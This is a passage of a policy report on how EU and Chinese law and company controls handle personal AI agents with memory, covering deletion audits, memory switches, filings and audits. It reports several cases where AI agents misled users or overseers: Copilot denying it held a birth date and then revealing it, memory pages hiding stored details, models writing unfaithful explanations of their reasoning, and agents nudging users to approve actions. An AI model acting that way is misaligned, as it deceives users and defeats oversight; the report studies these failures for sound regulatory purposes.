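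EU consumer law already forbids companies from misleading or unfairly pressuring consumers, and this includes companies that offer assistants. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the main directive with a regulation that would also cover addictive design and "unfair personalisation", according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Three of its articles would matter for agents, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains:

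- Article 10 would ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces for every company that deals with consumers online, and not only for platforms.
- Article 12 would ban ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data, or that target people the company knows with reasonable certainty are minors.
- Article 13 would ban personalized prices that are reasonably likely to harm people the company knows to be minors or vulnerable.

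Article 10 could help when a memory switch is hard to find or keeps turning back on. The DSA offers no remedy for these problems in a private chat. Article 12 would remove much of the doubt about ads based on ChatGPT's memory. Article 13 is weaker than China's pricing rule, because an agent could still lead an ordinary adult to a higher price based on past purchases.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the EU's member states still have to agree on a text, and the regulation would apply only 12 months after it entered into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well where AI agents are involved.

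### China's rules on humanlike AI

China's Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, already regulate one kind of assistant. According to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026), they cover services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide "sustained emotional interaction". They exclude customer service bots, question-and-answer services, workplace assistants, and tools for education and research, unless these involve that kind of interaction.

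The exclusions therefore depend on how the service interacts with people as well as on its purpose. An assistant that drafts reports is outside the measures. It is less clear whether they also exclude one whose user talks to it every night about a divorce, if it remembers the details and asks how the hearing went. Memory makes this kind of relationship easier to sustain, so companies may find it difficult to keep a general-purpose assistant clearly inside or outside the measures.

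The measures respond to risks including privacy leaks, harm to mental health, and dependence or addiction. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that platforms must set up anti-addiction systems, verify minors' identities and review content strictly. The 2022 Provisions already forbid algorithms that lead users to addiction, but the new measures extend this concern from the choice of content to a person's relationship with a machine.

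### Why Doubao and Qwen withdrew their custom agents

In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw custom agents from their assistants, Doubao and Qwen. These agents were versions of the assistant with a chosen name, personality and set of skills, which people used as tutors, helpers, fictional characters or companions. Doubao's feature would close on 15 July. Qwen's humanlike and user-created agents would be disabled on 10 July, six days after the notice, and its other agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, in June, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

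Ma and Zhang cite a Chinese news site's report that Doubao users could view and export their agents' details and conversations until 15 October, after which Doubao would permanently delete all related data. According to Chen, however, Doubao told users in its notice that ByteDance would handle the data under its privacy policy and that they could no longer see or recover it in the app. The difference matters because ByteDance could keep data that users can't see. Qwen told users that they would lose access to their agents' settings and past conversations after the shutdown.

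Some users protested because they were losing a longtime companion. An exported conversation would preserve the agent's messages, but not the agent.

The timing suggests that the companies were responding to the new measures, and Qwen's decision to disable its humanlike agents first fits this explanation. But Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", and Liu Dingding, an internet industry commentator quoted by Ma and Zhang, thinks the companies also had commercial reasons. Liu thinks they wanted to stop third parties from abusing the agents and to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects.

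These explanations are compatible. Users had created many of the agents, so the companies would have had to check a large number of personalities for emotional interaction, and the feature may not have earned enough to pay for that work. ByteDance had launched paid Doubao plans with agent capabilities in June, so it wasn't abandoning agents in general. Both companies also withdrew agents that the measures probably wouldn't have covered, such as tutors and work assistants.

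### Guidelines and an industry pact

China has also begun to address agents that act for their users. In May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies issued guidelines that define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told Ma and Zhang that users must keep the final right to know about an agent's decisions and to veto them. Such a right bears more directly on the problem of an unwanted booking than anything in the 2022 Provisions, but guidelines don't carry penalties of their own.

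In July, the Internet Society of China, an industry association, released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026), which calls the association the China Internet Association, reports that the first signatories were Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine and 27 other companies. The pact is voluntary and has no legal force. Breaking it might hurt a company's reputation, but a regulator could punish the company only under PIPL or another law.

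The pact could still matter if regulators later make its terms binding or use them to judge whether a company has acted responsibly. It also covers competing companies, so each may be more willing to limit the data its agents collect.

### Which duties apply

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Does it apply to a personal agent? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: access, correction and erasure | Applies | Erasure has conditions and exceptions |
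| GDPR: right to object | Applies in some cases | Whether the company relies on legitimate interests |
| PIPL: rights to copy, correct and delete | Applies | Whether the agent handles personal information |
| AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | Applies | Whether the harm is significant |
| AI Act: systemic risks of powerful models | Applies to the model's developer | Not to every company that builds an agent on the model |
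| EU law on unfair commercial practices | Applies | Whether the company deals with consumers |
| China's filing rules for generative AI | Apply to many public services | Whether the service can shape opinion or mobilize people |
| China's measures on humanlike AI | Apply to some agents | Whether there is sustained emotional interaction |
| 2022 Provisions: disclosure and personalization switch | May apply | Whether the CAC treats an assistant's answers as recommendations |
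| DSA: risk assessment, audits and data access | Will apply to ChatGPT by January 2027; already apply to X, including Grok | How much of ChatGPT the designation covers |
| DSA: non-profiled option | May apply to ChatGPT's search answers | Whether choosing sources counts as a recommender system |
| DSA: disclosure and ban on deceptive interfaces | Do not apply to a purely private chat | May apply if the assistant is part of an online platform |
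| Digital Fairness Act | Does not apply | Still a proposal |
| China's May 2026 guidelines and July 2026 industry pact | Not binding law | Regulators could adopt their terms later |

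## What would switching personalization off mean for an agent with memory?

Article 17 of China's 2022 Provisions and Article 38 of the DSA don't stop a company from keeping a user's profile while showing them a less personalized feed. If lawmakers applied the same idea to an agent with memory, the agent would have to ignore what it had saved about the user, but the company wouldn't have to delete it.

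For an agent with memory, switching personalization off can mean four things. The agent can stop saving details about the user, or it can stop using the ones it has saved. The company can delete those details, or it can also delete anything the agent inferred from them and any copies the agent made elsewhere.

### One diagnosis, four kinds of "off"

Suppose a man with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease, asks an agent in March to draft a letter to his employer about working from home. He mentions his diagnosis because it is relevant to the request, and the agent saves the diagnosis. In May, the agent plans his trip to Lisbon. It books an aisle seat near the toilet, saves a note that he prefers such seats, and emails the hotel about his condition. He may be glad of the seat but appalled by the email. In June he switches personalization off, and in July he asks for help with another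 trip.

| What "off" means | Effect on the July trip | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops saving details | None, because it still uses the diagnosis | Everything it saved before June |
| The agent stops using saved details | He gets the same plan as any other traveler | Everything it saved before June, ready for use if he switches personalization back on |
| The company deletes the saved diagnosis | The agent may still pick a seat near the toilet because of the separate note | The note about seats, the March chat and the email |
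| The company also removes inferences and copies | He gets the same plan as any other traveler | The hotel's copy of the email, which the company can't delete |

A setting that stops the agent from saving details would keep the diagnosis out of memory only if he used it before writing the letter, when he has no reason to think about travel. A setting that stops the agent from using saved details is closest to the switch that turns off personalization in a feed. He can easily reverse it if he misses the aisle seat, but the diagnosis stays in the company's systems.

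Deleting the diagnosis from memory may not last either, because the March chat still contains it. OpenAI warns that if a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and then back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history.

Inferences are the hardest to find. The note about seats doesn't mention a disease, so a search for health information could miss it, though someone reading the note might guess the disease. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, warns that systems can predict health conditions, political views and sexual orientation from preferences that seem harmless.

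### What the companies' controls do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google offer controls that combine these meanings in different ways.

| Control | Stops saving? | Stops using saved details? | Deletes saved details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | No | Partly; it reduces mentions | No |
| ChatGPT: delete and turn off memory | Yes | Yes | Those in the memory summary, but not past chats |
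| ChatGPT: temporary chat with personalization | For that chat | No | No |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat without personalization | For that chat | For that chat | No |
| Claude: pause memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude: reset memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot: turn off saved memories | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Gemini: turn off Personal Intelligence in a chat | No | For that chat | No |

When a user turns personalization off in a Gemini chat, that chat can still inform answers in other chats, and the next new chat starts with personalization on. This would surprise many people. It is reasonable for a control meant for one conversation, but it wouldn't pass the test that a user's choice to switch personalization off should last. To keep a chat out of the saved activity, the user has to open a temporary chat.

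A company can also change what the same switch does when it updates its product. In Microsoft's older Copilot app, turning off personalization and memory made Copilot "forget its memories" of past conversations. In the version released on 18 August 2026, turning off saved memories leaves the existing ones in place, and the user has to delete them separately.

Claude has changed in a similar way. Under its older memory system, deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's memory. Now memory entries remain after the user deletes the conversation, as ChatGPT's saved memories do, and the user has to delete them one by one or reset everything. But in OpenAI's browser, deleting the browsing history also deletes the associated memories. So memories can be linked to their source, at least when the source is a list of visited pages.

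None of the controls in the table removes every inference and copy. To remove one fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, and uploaded files, and disconnect any app that contains it. Disconnecting the app doesn't remove information from it that is already in earlier conversations.

Copies can also reach a company's other products. Microsoft gives the example of a chat about vacation ideas that leads Bing and MSN to show travel content. Users have to turn this off separately, so the man's plans for Lisbon could reach MSN even if he has turned off saved memories. His diagnosis shouldn't, because Microsoft says it designed Copilot not to use health information for personalization, whatever the user's settings.

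Companies still store and use some data after a user opts out. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, and Google keeps Gemini chats for up to 72 hours even when the user has turned off activity saving. OpenAI may also use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off. There is a good case for this if someone has recently talked about suicide.

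### How details get into memory

Agents often save information that their users didn't ask them to save. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT data that 80 people had requested under the GDPR and donated. Of these participants, 65 had at least one memory entry, and together they had 2,050. The study searched the message that led to each entry for terms such as "remember", "note that" and "save". Only 84 messages, about 4%, contained one, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries without a detected request.

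The true share of requested entries could be somewhat higher, because the search terms listed in the paper are all English and some of the 48 participants who lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain probably wrote in other languages. Still, the result is far enough from an even split that missed requests are unlikely to change the conclusion. Users may also welcome entries they didn't request.

ChatGPT also saved sensitive information. About 7% of entries contained data in the GDPR's special categories, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. Dash and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's policy that ChatGPT shouldn't save such information unless the user asks. The percentages are approximate because they used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and its labels matched those of human reviewers only 74% of the time on the GDPR categories.

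Most entries reflected what people had written, but some added guesses. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Another asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. These guesses are mild, but an agent could record a guess about someone's health in the same way.

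Dash and colleagues also suggest that older memories influence new ones. When they compared each entry with the current conversation and the memories created in it, an average of 70% of the entry's text matched. Adding memories from past conversations raised this to 84%. The increase could come simply from having more text to match, but if the researchers are right, deleting one entry may leave its influence in several others.

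Newer designs can give users even less time to intervene. Anthropic now has Claude save details during a conversation instead of summarizing it afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes a pause in which the user might have decided the exchange wasn't worth keeping.

### How the FORGETMENOT audit worked

FORGETMENOT, an audit by Jarin and colleagues, is the most detailed test of agents' memory so far. It covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 deliberately unusual personal details in 11 categories, including health, money, family and location.

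Each agent learned these details in one of two ways. In ordinary chats, the invented user revealed them while getting help with a task, such as writing an email, and never asked the agent to remember anything. In the other chats, the user pasted in a document that contained the details and phrases such as "remember this", then asked the agent to summarize or rewrite it. Anyone who forwards an old email to an agent could do this by accident.

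The researchers then tested three memory settings:

- all memory on
- chats deleted, but saved memories kept
- chats and saved memories both deleted, followed by a 48-hour wait

The auditors checked the agent's memory page, asked what it remembered about the user, and asked about each detail by name. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that required the detail or a demand for an answer within 60 seconds. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the responses.

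When the researchers asked Copilot directly for the user's birth date, it denied having that information, but it disclosed the date in response to an indirect prompt. A user who checks an agent's memory only by asking about it directly could therefore get a false answer.

The audit tested deletion, and none of the three settings was a pause or an "off" switch. It therefore provides no evidence on whether an agent stops using its memories when a user switches memory off without deleting them.

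### What the agents stored and what users could see

The table gives the share of the 83 details that each agent still stored after the researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. They counted a detail as stored if it appeared on the memory page or if the agent revealed it when asked directly. Replika's two storage figures are calculated from the published averages.

| Agent | Stored after ordinary chats | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by questions about each detail | Stored after pasted text |
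|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 71% | 84% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 48% | 47% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 25% | 47% |

(The third and fourth columns are also for ordinary chats.)

ChatGPT stored 91% of the health details, so it would probably have kept the man's diagnosis from his letter. Claude stored the least overall but kept all the financial details. The pasted text made four of the five agents store more; Replika stored less, for reasons that aren't clear. Claude saved none of the identifiers after ordinary chats but half of them after the pasted text, including legal names and phone numbers.

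After ordinary chats, the memory pages showed an average of about 21% of the details, while specific questions revealed about 42%. The pages therefore showed users roughly half of what an agent would disclose if they asked about each detail. Jarin and colleagues describe the pages as revealing around 20% less than the agents stored, but that figure is a difference in percentage points and makes the problem sound smaller than it is. After the pasted text, the average difference was 25.5 points.

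Gemini and Copilot account for more than half of the average difference, because their pages showed none of the details after ordinary chats. Claude did best, as its page and answers revealed the same number of details. The combined total was a little higher, so the two lists weren't identical.

### What came back after deletion

The next table shows how often an agent revealed a detail when the researchers asked for it by name. "Before" means they had deleted only the chats, and "after" means they had also deleted the saved memories. Replika's "before" figures are again calculated from the averages. The last column covers all kinds of prompts and both ways of giving the agent the details.

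| Agent | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after | Overall average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

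Deletion worked fairly well for Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT still disclosed a history of ulcerative colitis, drug use, estrangement from parents and an approved work visa. Copilot disclosed names, diet and family details in one version of the test, and an eating disorder in the other. Replika disclosed mental health problems, self-harm and, after the pasted text, suicidal thoughts.

Copilot's results are hard to explain. Deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after the pasted text. One failed or delayed deletion could have caused this, so the exact percentages for each product may not be stable.

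Gemini's results also suggest that deletion can take time. The researchers couldn't find the button that was supposed to delete all of Gemini's memories, so they repeated the steps for deleting chats. Disclosures after ordinary chats still fell from about 10% to zero. The 48-hour wait may explain the drop. If so, some of the "hidden" memory in the earlier test was information Google was still deleting. Some of what ChatGPT disclosed might also have disappeared later.

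The audit was also limited to two invented people and free accounts. Jarin and colleagues don't describe a control group of accounts that had never received the details, so it's hard to tell how many correct answers were lucky guesses. An agent is unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis, but it could guess someone's relationship status. The AI grading is probably a smaller problem, since GPT-4.1 matched human judgments on 99% of 500 sampled responses.

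The results may already be out of date for some products, because Microsoft released its new Copilot app in August and Anthropic has moved most users to a new memory system. But the prompts were fairly simple, and a determined attacker might extract more.

### Is an agent without memory good enough?

A chronological feed may be less interesting than a profiled one, but it does the same job. An agent without memory can also do many tasks, such as drafting a letter or comparing flights, if the user supplies the details each time. ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats already let users turn off memory for single conversations.

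An agent with personalization switched off would work much less well for long projects. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of two users, Alice and Bob. Alice gets recipe advice as part of a long-term project and only occasionally asks about travel. Bob is planning his honeymoon over many conversations but wants a quick recipe now and then. If both turn memory off, Alice has to explain her cooking project again each time and Bob his honeymoon, while neither loses much on the subject they only occasionally ask about.

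An agent that could tell these cases apart could leave out passing remarks and would need less memory. The same researchers tested this with 20 simulated users whose conversations covered 15 to 20 months, or up to 32 months in a version where their habits changed. The system had to decide whether each session belonged to a long project and save only those that did. With perfect sorting, it kept substantially more of the important details in the same amount of storage. The sorting methods they tried brought only small gains, so software can't yet be trusted to make this choice for the user.

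An agent without memory falls back on habits from its training, so it isn't neutral. Those habits are harder for users to check than a chronological feed's rule of showing the newest post first. Gârbacea argues that training on averaged preferences produces a model for an "average user" who may not exist, and serves people with minority preferences worst. Gârbacea also cites a benchmark on which personalized models did 15–30% better, but it measures output quality, not whether people wanted the agent to keep their data.

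A memory-free mode is worth requiring for people who want it, and they lose little by using it for one-off tasks. But if the only alternative is full memory, the man with colitis must either explain his condition every time he travels or let the agent use that information in every context.

An agent that used only what its user deliberately gave it would be a better equivalent of the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user chose to follow. ChatGPT's custom instructions, which users write themselves, already work roughly like this. An agent limited to these instructions and the memories users had asked it to save would leave out most of the entries that Dash and colleagues found, but users could still avoid repeating themselves.

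### Control by topic, task or purpose

Claude offers control by topic, saving information on sensitive subjects only if the user opts in. It displays a notice each time it saves something sensitive and deletes those entries if the user opts out again. It never saves some information, such as government ID numbers and immigration status, even on request. Google takes a softer approach. According to its *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about health but will discuss it if the user asks.

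A topic setting would keep the diagnosis out of Claude's memory by default, but the diagnosis would still be in the March chat, which Claude can search for a paying user unless the user turns off chat search separately. The setting is also too broad for someone who wants the agent to consider a disease when it books a flight but not when it writes to a colleague. And it could miss the note about aisle seats, which looks like a travel preference.

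Control by task handles some of this better. With ChatGPT's optional project-only memory, chats in a project can draw on each other but not on chats outside it, and outside chats can't draw on them. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project. If the man writes his letter in a work project, his travel plans won't draw on the diagnosis. But he has to set up the project in advance, and he has to mention the disease again if he wants help with seats.

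Control by purpose would fit his wishes best. He could let the agent use the diagnosis to choose a seat but not to write to hotels, select ads or train models. Copilot's separate switch for personalized ads is a simple version of this, but it covers all of a user's data at once. Distinguishing between uses matters in practice because Gemini disclosed stored details to outside email recipients in a separate part of the FORGETMENOT audit.

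*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and suggests that regulators could require some of the controls found in them. One lets users write their own rules, including when the agent must ask for approval. The man could write, "Ask me before you tell anyone about my health." The agent would then have to recognize that requesting a room near a toilet might also reveal something about his health. The paper warns that agents may misread vague rules, or subtly push users to approve the agents' proposed actions.

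### Proposals for better controls

Feng and colleagues also propose requiring companies to let users inspect and edit an agent's memory, including what the agent has inferred about them. They want rules to stop companies from hiding the memory page deep in a settings menu. Some companies already provide such pages because they make the product more useful, and the researchers recommend that regulators concentrate on features that companies have less reason to offer. By that logic, regulators may do better to focus on making the page complete than on requiring it to exist, because users can't correct or delete entries that it leaves out.

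Jarin and colleagues would require companies to disclose all user information that can influence an agent's future behavior. They would also require "functional deletion", meaning that an agent can no longer retrieve the deleted information or use it in answers or actions. An outsider could test such deletion with invented users, as the audit did, without access to the company's systems. But the test would not detect a copy that the company keeps and the agent never uses, so the law would still need a separate rule on storage.

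Gârbacea would sort behavior into three groups:

- An agent may freely adapt its tone, format and level of detail.
- It may adapt on sensitive subjects, or for vulnerable people, only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.
- It must not adapt facts, safety information or limits on harm to others.

In the travel example, the agent could keep its plans short because the man likes short answers, but it would need safeguards before using his diagnosis. It would have to give him the same accurate rules on carrying medicine as it gives anyone else. Gârbacea also wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and to set preferences that override its guesses.

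A different approach is to keep sensitive details out of the conversation. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a message before the user sends it, so "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that more than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. Rewriting works for general questions, but it can't help the man with his letter, which has to state that he has the disease.

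### How many choices people can manage

The main objection to detailed controls is that they tire people. The Amsterdam court accepted that users tire of having to select a feed setting again and again, and an agent could ask for many more decisions. Feng and colleagues warn that too much detail can overwhelm users and that frequent interruptions disrupt their work. People may also stop paying attention and approve everything.

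The study of ChatGPT entries gives a rough idea of how often users would have to approve memories. In conversations that produced at least one memory, ChatGPT saved something after about one message in 11. Asking for approval each time would quickly become annoying. If the agent asked only about the 7% of entries with special-category data, it would ask about once every 160 messages. Most people could probably tolerate that, but the software would have to recognize sensitive information more reliably than GPT-4o did in the study.

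Jarin and colleagues recommend stricter controls for more sensitive information. Ordinary details would remain easy to use, while riskier ones would need consent or a PIN. They also suggest that an agent show a short notice when it saves something, stating the information's category, purpose and expected storage time. A notice is less disruptive than a request for approval, but people may learn to ignore it.

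Defaults can further reduce the number of decisions. An agent could leave health information out of memory and ask to use it only when it would make a clear difference, such as when choosing a seat. The man would then decide about a specific use when the flight came up, instead of guessing in March what he might want in July. But the agent could ask only if it still had access to the diagnosis, through the March chat or a restricted store, so this approach limits use more than storage.

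Feng and colleagues recommend testing interface rules on users, because a well-meant requirement can backfire. To test memory controls, a regulator could ask people to stop an agent from using one health detail when it plans travel, then check a month later whether they had succeeded. It could also record how long they took and how many gave up.

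## Could registration, disclosure and audits work for agents?

A memory control is useful only if it does what the company claims. China's filings and the EU's disclosures and audits have revealed fairly little about how feeds behave. Agents are harder to describe and test than feeds because each user's agent has a different memory. These tools could still work for agents, but regulators would have to change what companies file, what they explain and how auditors test.

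### What would a company file?

A personal agent often combines parts from several companies. Suppose the man with ulcerative colitis books his next trip through a travel start-up's agent. The start-up rents its model from one company and its memory system from another, and connects both to email and booking tools. A regulator could ask for a filing about any of these parts or about the finished product.

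| Subject of the filing | What officials would learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Who developed it and how they tested it | What the start-up lets the agent remember |
| The memory system | How it saves, retrieves and deletes details | What the agent uses those details for |
| The connected tools | Which accounts and services the agent can reach | Whether a saved diagnosis could end up in an email |
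| The finished product | How the parts work together | Faults in parts that the start-up can't inspect |

The main filing should cover the finished product, because the same model can be harmless in one product and risky in another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, but only four had a safety report on the agent itself.

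The company that offers a product may not be able to take responsibility for all of it. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use of those agents, and the businesses can't inspect the underlying model. A company's filing should therefore name its suppliers, who would be responsible for their own parts.

Some proposals would register individual agents instead. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a "single" agent is often a group of running copies based on several models, and that agents can copy themselves, split and merge. If the travel agent starts ten copies of itself to compare hotels, it isn't obvious whether the registry should list one agent or ten.

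Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose an ID that works like a license plate. A hotel could see that someone is responsible for an agent without learning who, and could ask the registry to trace that person if something went wrong. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes three levels of registration, from a basic identifier to a level that requires a bond.

China is moving in a similar direction. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a national standard that introduces digital IDs for agents. The May 2026 guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, also suggest exploring registration platforms that list an agent's developer, capabilities, interfaces and certifications.

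These IDs would help establish who is responsible for an agent's actions. But neither the guidelines nor Hadfield and colleagues' list of standard fields includes what the agent remembers. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's registration requirement for high-risk AI systems also doesn't cover the data a system acts on, and it probably misses most agents. For memory, registering each service once makes more sense than registering every copy of the agent it runs.

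### Why filings go out of date

A filing describes a product at one moment, but the travel agent could change several times in a month. The supplier may replace the model, and the start-up may rewrite the agent's hidden instructions or connect a new booking tool. The agent's memory of each user also changes with almost every conversation, so two people who make the same request can get different hotels. A registry couldn't keep up with all these memories, and collecting them would create a serious privacy risk.

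If the start-up changed its instructions every week and had to report each change, as China's filing rules may require, it would file about 50 updates a year. Officials would probably not have time to read them all.

Companies could avoid most of these updates to their filings by describing limits on the agent's behavior instead of the model itself. A limit such as "The agent doesn't save health information unless the user agrees" can stay true through many model updates. But a model update can break a limit by accident. For instance, a new model might fail to recognize the name of a bowel medication as health information and save it without asking. The company should therefore repeat its tests after each major model update. It should also report any change to a limit immediately.

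Software registries can help keep track of the parts of an agent. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes a registry of agents with signed manifests, which are structured descriptions that list the other software each agent depends on. Publishers could also mark a version as outdated or revoke it. If a memory system turned out to have a deletion fault, a regulator could use these lists to find every product that relied on it. A signature shows who published a manifest and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true.

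Hadfield and colleagues also propose "model deployment cards", which companies could publish every quarter to report how their models behave in use. They suggest including figures on misuse, reliability and honesty toward users. A version for agents with memory could add the share of memory entries that users requested and the number of failed deletions. Hadfield and colleagues expect the reporting to be manageable because AI developers already have most of the data for their proposed cards, though a small company that rents its model might not.

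### Five questions for a useful filing

A filing could be much shorter than China's current documents and still tell users more. The answers below are for the imaginary travel agent.

| Question | Example of a useful answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What may the agent save? | Travel preferences and past bookings; health details only with the user's agreement | Mention health details from test accounts and look for them later |
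| For how long? | Until the user deletes them, or a year after the last booking; backups for another 30 days | Delete a detail, wait, test the agent and inspect the backups |
| Who can read it? | The user, the agent and four support staff; hotels see only what the user approves | Check access records and the messages hotels receive |
| What may it influence? | The choice of flights and hotels, but not prices or advertising | Compare accounts that differ in one saved detail |
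| Who pays? | Users pay nothing; hotels pay a commission of 5–15% | Compare recommendations with the commissions |

The last question matters because an agent may offer only one or two hotels. If it regularly picks those that pay 15%, the user should at least know that the start-up earns more from them. None of the answers contains personal data, and few would reveal trade secrets, so the registry could publish them in full.

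Ding and colleagues describe six properties of stored information that governance has to address. Most overlap with the table, but two raise further questions about whether the company can trace an entry to its source and whether it can undo the effects of a wrong one. For example, if the agent confuses the man's diagnosis with his brother's, correcting the entry won't change a booking the agent has already made.

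China's May guidelines would require filing, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, they rely on self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation. A personal agent is hard to place in either category because a single conversation can go from drafting an invitation to discussing a diagnosis. Regulators could ask for the five answers in both categories and reserve the heavier duties for agents that save sensitive information or can cause serious harm.

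### Explaining a single decision

If the travel agent's provider had to disclose its "main parameters", as platforms do for feeds under the DSA, it might write, "We use your request, saved memories, past chats and connected apps." This would be accurate for almost every answer, so it wouldn't help the man understand any particular one.

He would learn much more from an explanation of one choice, such as "I chose this hotel because every room has a private bathroom and you have ulcerative colitis." He could then correct the fact or tell the agent not to use it. But the model also writes this explanation, and it may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the choice. TikTok's false explanation about commenting on similar videos shows that even a much simpler system can give a false reason.

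Feng and colleagues warn that visible reasoning helps oversight only if it accurately reflects the agent's internal processes. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues that they cite, found that models often followed hints placed in test questions without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The problem may be smaller or larger for agents, since current models are newer and choosing a hotel is a different task, but the result is a good reason not to treat an agent's explanation as proof of how it made a choice.

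A log of the entries the software retrieved is more reliable, because the software can record them without asking the model. For the hotel booking, the log might list the diagnosis, a note about aisle seats and the man's budget. This would prove that the diagnosis was in the model's input, but not that it affected the choice of hotel.

Several studies in Ding and colleagues' survey suggest that this difference matters. In one, agents often answered wrongly even though they had the right fact available. In another, agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they had recalled those corrections. A log can also be too vague. If the agent reads one long summary of the user before every answer, the user learns almost nothing from an entry marked "memory summary".

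The company could test whether the diagnosis mattered by running the request repeatedly with and without it. If the agent picks a particular hotel in 16 of 20 runs with the diagnosis and in 5 of 20 without it, the diagnosis probably influenced the choice. If the results are the same, the diagnosis may still have had an influence, because the note about aisle seats may have led the agent to the same hotel when the diagnosis was missing. To test this, the company would have to remove related entries together.

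Repeating every request many times would be slow and expensive, so this method suits audits and disputed decisions. For ordinary use, companies could show the retrieved entries under each booking and label the agent's explanation as its own account. Detailed records are already feasible for some products. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents displayed detailed traces of their actions and reasoning. To avoid overwhelming users, the default view should probably list only a few entries, with the full log available on request.

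### Why one test account is not enough

An auditor who tests an agent with one new account might find no problem, because the agent has almost no information about its user and couldn't reveal, for example, a diagnosis it had never received. An account with years of conversations, connected email and a shared family calendar could produce very different results. The account's language, subscription plan and country may matter too.

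Small choices can change an audit's conclusions. Solarova and colleagues cite platform research in which test-account settings and session length meaningfully affected the results. In FORGETMENOT, the results also depended on how the invented users shared their details.

Invented users are still a good starting point because auditors know what each one has told the agent. They can give two accounts the same history except for one unusual detail, then check whether only the agent given that detail reveals or uses it. They can also delete the detail from some copies of an account and leave it in others. They would vary the users' age, language, health, family situation and length of history to represent more of the population.

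Repeated trials are necessary because an agent can respond differently to the same request. If it reveals a deleted diagnosis in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent tests catch it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem appears in 2% of tests, ten tests have only an 18% chance of catching it. An auditor would need 149 tests for a 95% chance. The tests must also be independent, which is difficult when the agent has memory. Asking "Do I still have ulcerative colitis?" could put the disease back into that memory and affect later tests, so auditors should run each test on a fresh copy of the account.

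Jarin and colleagues ran 732 sessions per agent for only two invented people, and collecting the data for all five agents took about 400 hours. Testing 50 such people at the same depth would take 18,300 sessions per agent. Auditors could reduce the number of sessions by running the full set once a year and a smaller set after each major update.

### What access auditors need

Jarin and colleagues worked from outside the companies, so they had to deal with defenses against automated accounts and couldn't inspect hidden memory. An official auditor would need more access:

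- permission to run automated accounts, and a way to copy and reset them
- everything the company stores about the test accounts, including entries that users can't see
- the retrieval logs for those accounts
- notice of any change to the model, instructions or memory system during the audit
- access to backups and related systems, which may hold copies that the agent never uses

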